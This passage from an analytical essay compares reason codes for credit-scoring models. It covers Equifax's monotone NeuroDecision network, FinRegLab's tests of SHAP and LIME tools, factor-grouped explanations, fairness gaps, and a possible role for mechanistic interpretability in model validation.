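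The lender also has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, points out that SHAP, which computes approximate Shapley values, often starts from the average score instead of the maximum. If the average applicant's oldest account is eight years old, a ten-year-old account counts in the applicant's favour and cannot be a reason for refusal. The same account loses points when it is measured against the maximum. The official commentary on Regulation B allows comparisons with the average applicant or with people who only just passed.

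Reporting an interaction as its own reason would be more precise but might mislead applicants. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage is large. An applicant told that the combination mattered might hurry to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

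### Equifax's test of its own method

McBurnett and colleagues work for Equifax, which sells a monotone neural network called NeuroDecision. They compared it with an unconstrained network trained to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on subprime car loans. Both networks used the same 56 variables and learned from a sample of 200,000 consumers. They calculated reason codes for both networks by points below maximum, and 99.79% of the unconstrained network's codes differed from NeuroDecision's in content or order.

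Some of the unconstrained network's behaviour was clearly unacceptable. It gave higher scores to people who owed more in overdue payments, which the researchers attribute to correlations between variables. It also raised one consumer's score because they still owed 98% of the original amount on installment loans.

In another comparison, the researchers trained NeuroDecision and an unconstrained XGBoost model on 45,000 customers of a European lender. They were almost equally accurate, with Gini coefficients of 0.421 and 0.424 (equivalent to AUCs of about 0.71). But XGBoost scored some customers above an imaginary applicant with the supposedly best value on every variable. For one of these customers, high loan payments relative to income raised the score most.

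These examples are good evidence that an accurate unconstrained model can produce absurd reasons, but neither they nor the 99.79% figure shows how often this happens. That figure counts any change in order as a difference and treats NeuroDecision's codes as correct. A refused applicant is entitled to the reasons behind the lender's actual decision, so two models that score people differently should often give different reasons.

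Large differences between models are also normal. When Blattner and Spiess applied the same SHAP-based tools to an XGBoost model and a neural network trained on the same credit records, only 1.2 of the four variables listed for each model matched on average. Equifax could have trained NeuroDecision twice from different random weights and counted how many codes changed. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 99.79% comes from the constraints.

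McBurnett and colleagues also tried to explain NeuroDecision with a logistic regression on the same variables, and 95% of the codes differed. They take this as a reason to reject such stand-in models altogether. But they apparently fitted the regression to predict defaults rather than to imitate the network's scores, so it was a weak example of a post hoc explanation.

### Independent tests of post hoc tools

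FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation whose funders include JPMorgan Chase, ran a better test of post hoc explanations with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess at Stanford. They tested tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source versions, on models trained with American credit records from 2009 to 2017. To test explanations of refusals, they used each tool to identify the four variables most responsible for rejecting each of 3,000 credit card applicants. An applicant counted as rejected if an XGBoost model estimated their risk of default at above 10%.

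Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's prediction, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests. In the first, they found applicants with very similar values on the four named variables. If those variables explained the rejection, the model should have rejected the similar applicants too. In the second, they improved the four variables and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The table gives the average results for the complex models, XGBoost and a neural network with hundreds of input variables.

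| How the tool chose the four variables | Similar applicants accepted | Change in predicted risk | Rejected applicants accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest harmful contributions | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant. It did much better on a logistic regression, where the relationships are already linear. The SHAP tools did well on both types of model if they listed only variables that had counted against the applicant. Tools that ranked SHAP values by size, ignoring direction, did worse, probably because they sometimes listed variables that had helped the applicant.

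The best tools therefore found variables that mattered, even in models with hundreds of variables. The tests show only that these variables were better than random or closely correlated ones, not that they were the most important. Different SHAP tools also gave different reasons for the same rejection. On the complex models, pairs of the best tools agreed on an average of 1.8 of the four variables, so the reasons a rejected applicant receives may partly depend on which software the lender bought.

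Equifax focused on whether the reasons make sense, while FinRegLab tested whether they match the model. If a model raises people's scores for being further behind on their payments, a faithful tool should reveal this, even though it makes no sense as a reason. A validator could then reject the model, but the lender would still have nothing sensible to tell an applicant it had already refused. A monotonicity constraint prevents this kind of mistake, and a lender can still use SHAP on the constrained model. When McBurnett and colleagues did this, with the best value of every variable as the reference, no variable in their examples had a contribution in the wrong direction.

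### A vocabulary made for reason codes

Points below maximum can also understate a problem that is spread over several variables. Credit bureaus derive thousands of variables from a small amount of raw data, and many of them measure nearly the same thing. Suppose an applicant loses 25 points for payments 30 days late, 20 for payments 60 days late, 15 for payments 90 days late and 30 for a short credit history. If the lender ranks the variables separately, the short history comes first, even though the applicant lost twice as many points (60) for late payments.

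Turner and McBurnett, who also work at Equifax, deal with this by grouping variables into "explanatory concepts". They find the groups by factor analysis, a statistical method that describes many correlated variables in terms of a few hidden quantities called common factors:

$$Z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{q} \ell_{ij} F_j + \varepsilon_i$$

*Z*ᵢ is an input variable on a standard scale, *F*ⱼ is a common factor, ℓᵢⱼ measures how strongly the two are linked, and εᵢ is the part of *Z*ᵢ that the factors do not explain. A factor linked to all the counts of late payments might be called "delinquency".

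The credit model still uses the original variables, and the factors only explain it. To calculate the points lost for delinquency, the lender sets every variable in that group to its best value at once and sees how far the score rises. In a logistic regression, this rise equals the sum of the variables' separate losses on the log-odds scale, but in a neural network the lender has to recalculate the score because the separate losses don't sum to the total.

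A small simulation shows why a group of correlated variables can be more reliable than its members. Turner and McBurnett generated five datasets with two highly correlated variables and fitted a logistic regression to each. The first variable's standardised coefficient ranged from −0.07 to 0.10, so even its sign was uncertain. The sum of the two coefficients ranged only from 0.15 to 0.19.

The paper uses this stability to justify weaker constraints. Each factor must have a monotone effect on the score, but a single variable within its group can have the wrong sign. This lets the model use more correlated variables, which should make it more accurate, but it also weakens the guarantee. An applicant who improves one variable in a group while the others stay the same could lose points, so the paper's claim that people who act on these reason codes "will always improve their credit score" does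 not follow.

The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, since both describe many numbers in terms of hidden quantities that people then name. But factor analysis works on the input variables, so a factor describes how borrowers' records vary, not what the network computes. The names are also partly the developer's choice. Different rotations of the factors can fit the data equally well, and Turner and McBurnett require the factors they use to be interpretable. This is reasonable for a notice applicants have to understand, but it means the concepts are no evidence of how the model represents borrowers.

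The FinRegLab tests give some independent support for grouping. When Blattner and Spiess sorted variables by hand into 14 categories, such as credit limit and severe delinquency, agreement between the best SHAP tools on the complex models rose from 1.8 reasons out of four to about 2.3. Some agreement is inevitable with fewer categories to choose from. But FinRegLab argues that grouping makes the notices more meaningful, because a single variable among hundreds has little effect.

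### What the guarantee leaves out

A lender can obey every monotonicity constraint and still refuse one group much more often than another. If it approves 36% of minority applicants and 50% of others, its adverse impact ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is 0.72. Requiring predicted risk to rise with missed payments will not close this gap if the groups differ in how often they have missed payments.

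FinRegLab compared ways of reducing such gaps. Removing or adjusting the few variables that contributed most made the models less accurate and barely fairer. Automated methods that trained models for both accuracy and a smaller gap did much better. Fairness, like monotonicity, seems easier to build into a model than to add afterwards, but it needs its own constraint or objective.

Even a variable with a sensible direction can cause legal trouble. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve's warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. The federal rules on discrimination are also in dispute. In October 2026, the National Urban League and a group of community developers sued the CFPB for eliminating or narrowing three protections in Regulation B, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback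 of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents the plaintiffs. Whatever the court decides, a monotonicity certificate will not show that a lender complies with the discrimination rules.

Reason codes are also a poor guide to what a refused applicant should do next. Blattner and Spiess asked companies to find each of the 3,000 rejected applicants a realistic path to approval within a year. For the XGBoost model, the proposed changes got an average of 36% of applicants approved. The most successful tool reached 98%, but only by changing an average of 235 variables per person. Paths were easier to find for the logistic regression, where one tool got everyone approved with four changes each, but more than half of those changes were outside the range the researchers had seen anyone achieve in a year.

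A monotonicity constraint would prevent a suggested change from worsening the score, provided the other variables stay the same. But someone who pays off a credit card may do it with a personal loan, which worsens another variable. A partial improvement may also leave the score unchanged, because a monotone curve can be flat in places. McBurnett and colleagues therefore claim too much when they conclude that a consumer who responds to a constrained model's reasons will always get a better score. Even a better score doesn't mean the person has become more likely to repay, since a model trained on past records learns which variables are correlated with default, whether or not they cause it.

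The constraints do not make predicted probabilities accurate either. If a lender halved every predicted risk, the model would still be monotone, but it would predict half as many defaults. Equifax's car loan networks, for example, were trained on a sample weighted so that half of the borrowers had defaulted. A model trained this way will greatly overestimate risk in a population where, say, 10% default, unless the lender corrects for the weighting. Validators find such errors by comparing predictions with outcomes, which they have to do whether or not a model is constrained.

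Equifax claims that constraints help models stay accurate when the economy changes. McBurnett and colleagues explain that building a model takes about 25 months of data and testing it takes at least another year, so conditions may have changed before a lender starts using it. They report that unconstrained networks did worse than NeuroDecision on later data in every comparison they had made, because the unconstrained networks had fitted noise in the older data.

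Results from a project in Spain are less clear. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) describes tests, supervised by the Bank of Spain, on three years of consumer loans from Sabadell, a large Spanish bank. The table shows how much each model improved on logistic regression when tested on later loans.

| Model | Improvement on later loans |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.5% |
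| XGBoost with monotonicity constraints | 2.6% |
| NeuroDecision | 2.0% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 1.3% |

NeuroDecision beat the unconstrained network by only 0.1 percentage points, and constraints made XGBoost worse. All the machine learning models beat logistic regression, so a lender would still have gained by replacing logistic regression with a constrained model. But three years of loans from one bank cannot show how any of these models would perform in a severe recession. A constrained model would keep the direction of each variable's effect fixed, but default rates could be very different from its predictions.

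### A possible use for mechanistic interpretability

The "interpretability measures" in the Federal Reserve guidance could include mechanistic interpretability, but the guidance does not require it. The evidence from Equifax and FinRegLab comes from constraints and post hoc explanations instead.

Mechanistic interpretability may be more useful to validators than to lenders producing reason codes. A refused applicant needs a short list of facts from their own record, and a feature inside the network would first have to be translated back into those facts. FinRegLab notes that existing tools cannot directly identify the hidden features or interactions in a complex model, and that people in the industry disagree about whether lenders need to know them. A network could, for example, combine several harmless variables into a proxy for race. Validators could look for such a proxy with probes and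 activation patching, but they would need data on applicants' race, or estimates of it.

Tabular foundation models make the problem harder because their predictions also depend on the past borrowers in the table. McBurnett and colleagues argue that a credit decision should use only the applicant's own data, which would rule these models out. That seems stricter than the US rules on giving reasons, which let lenders compare an applicant with others. A lender could still calculate points below maximum by keeping the table fixed and changing the applicant's values, but without a monotonicity guarantee it would have to search for the best value of each input.
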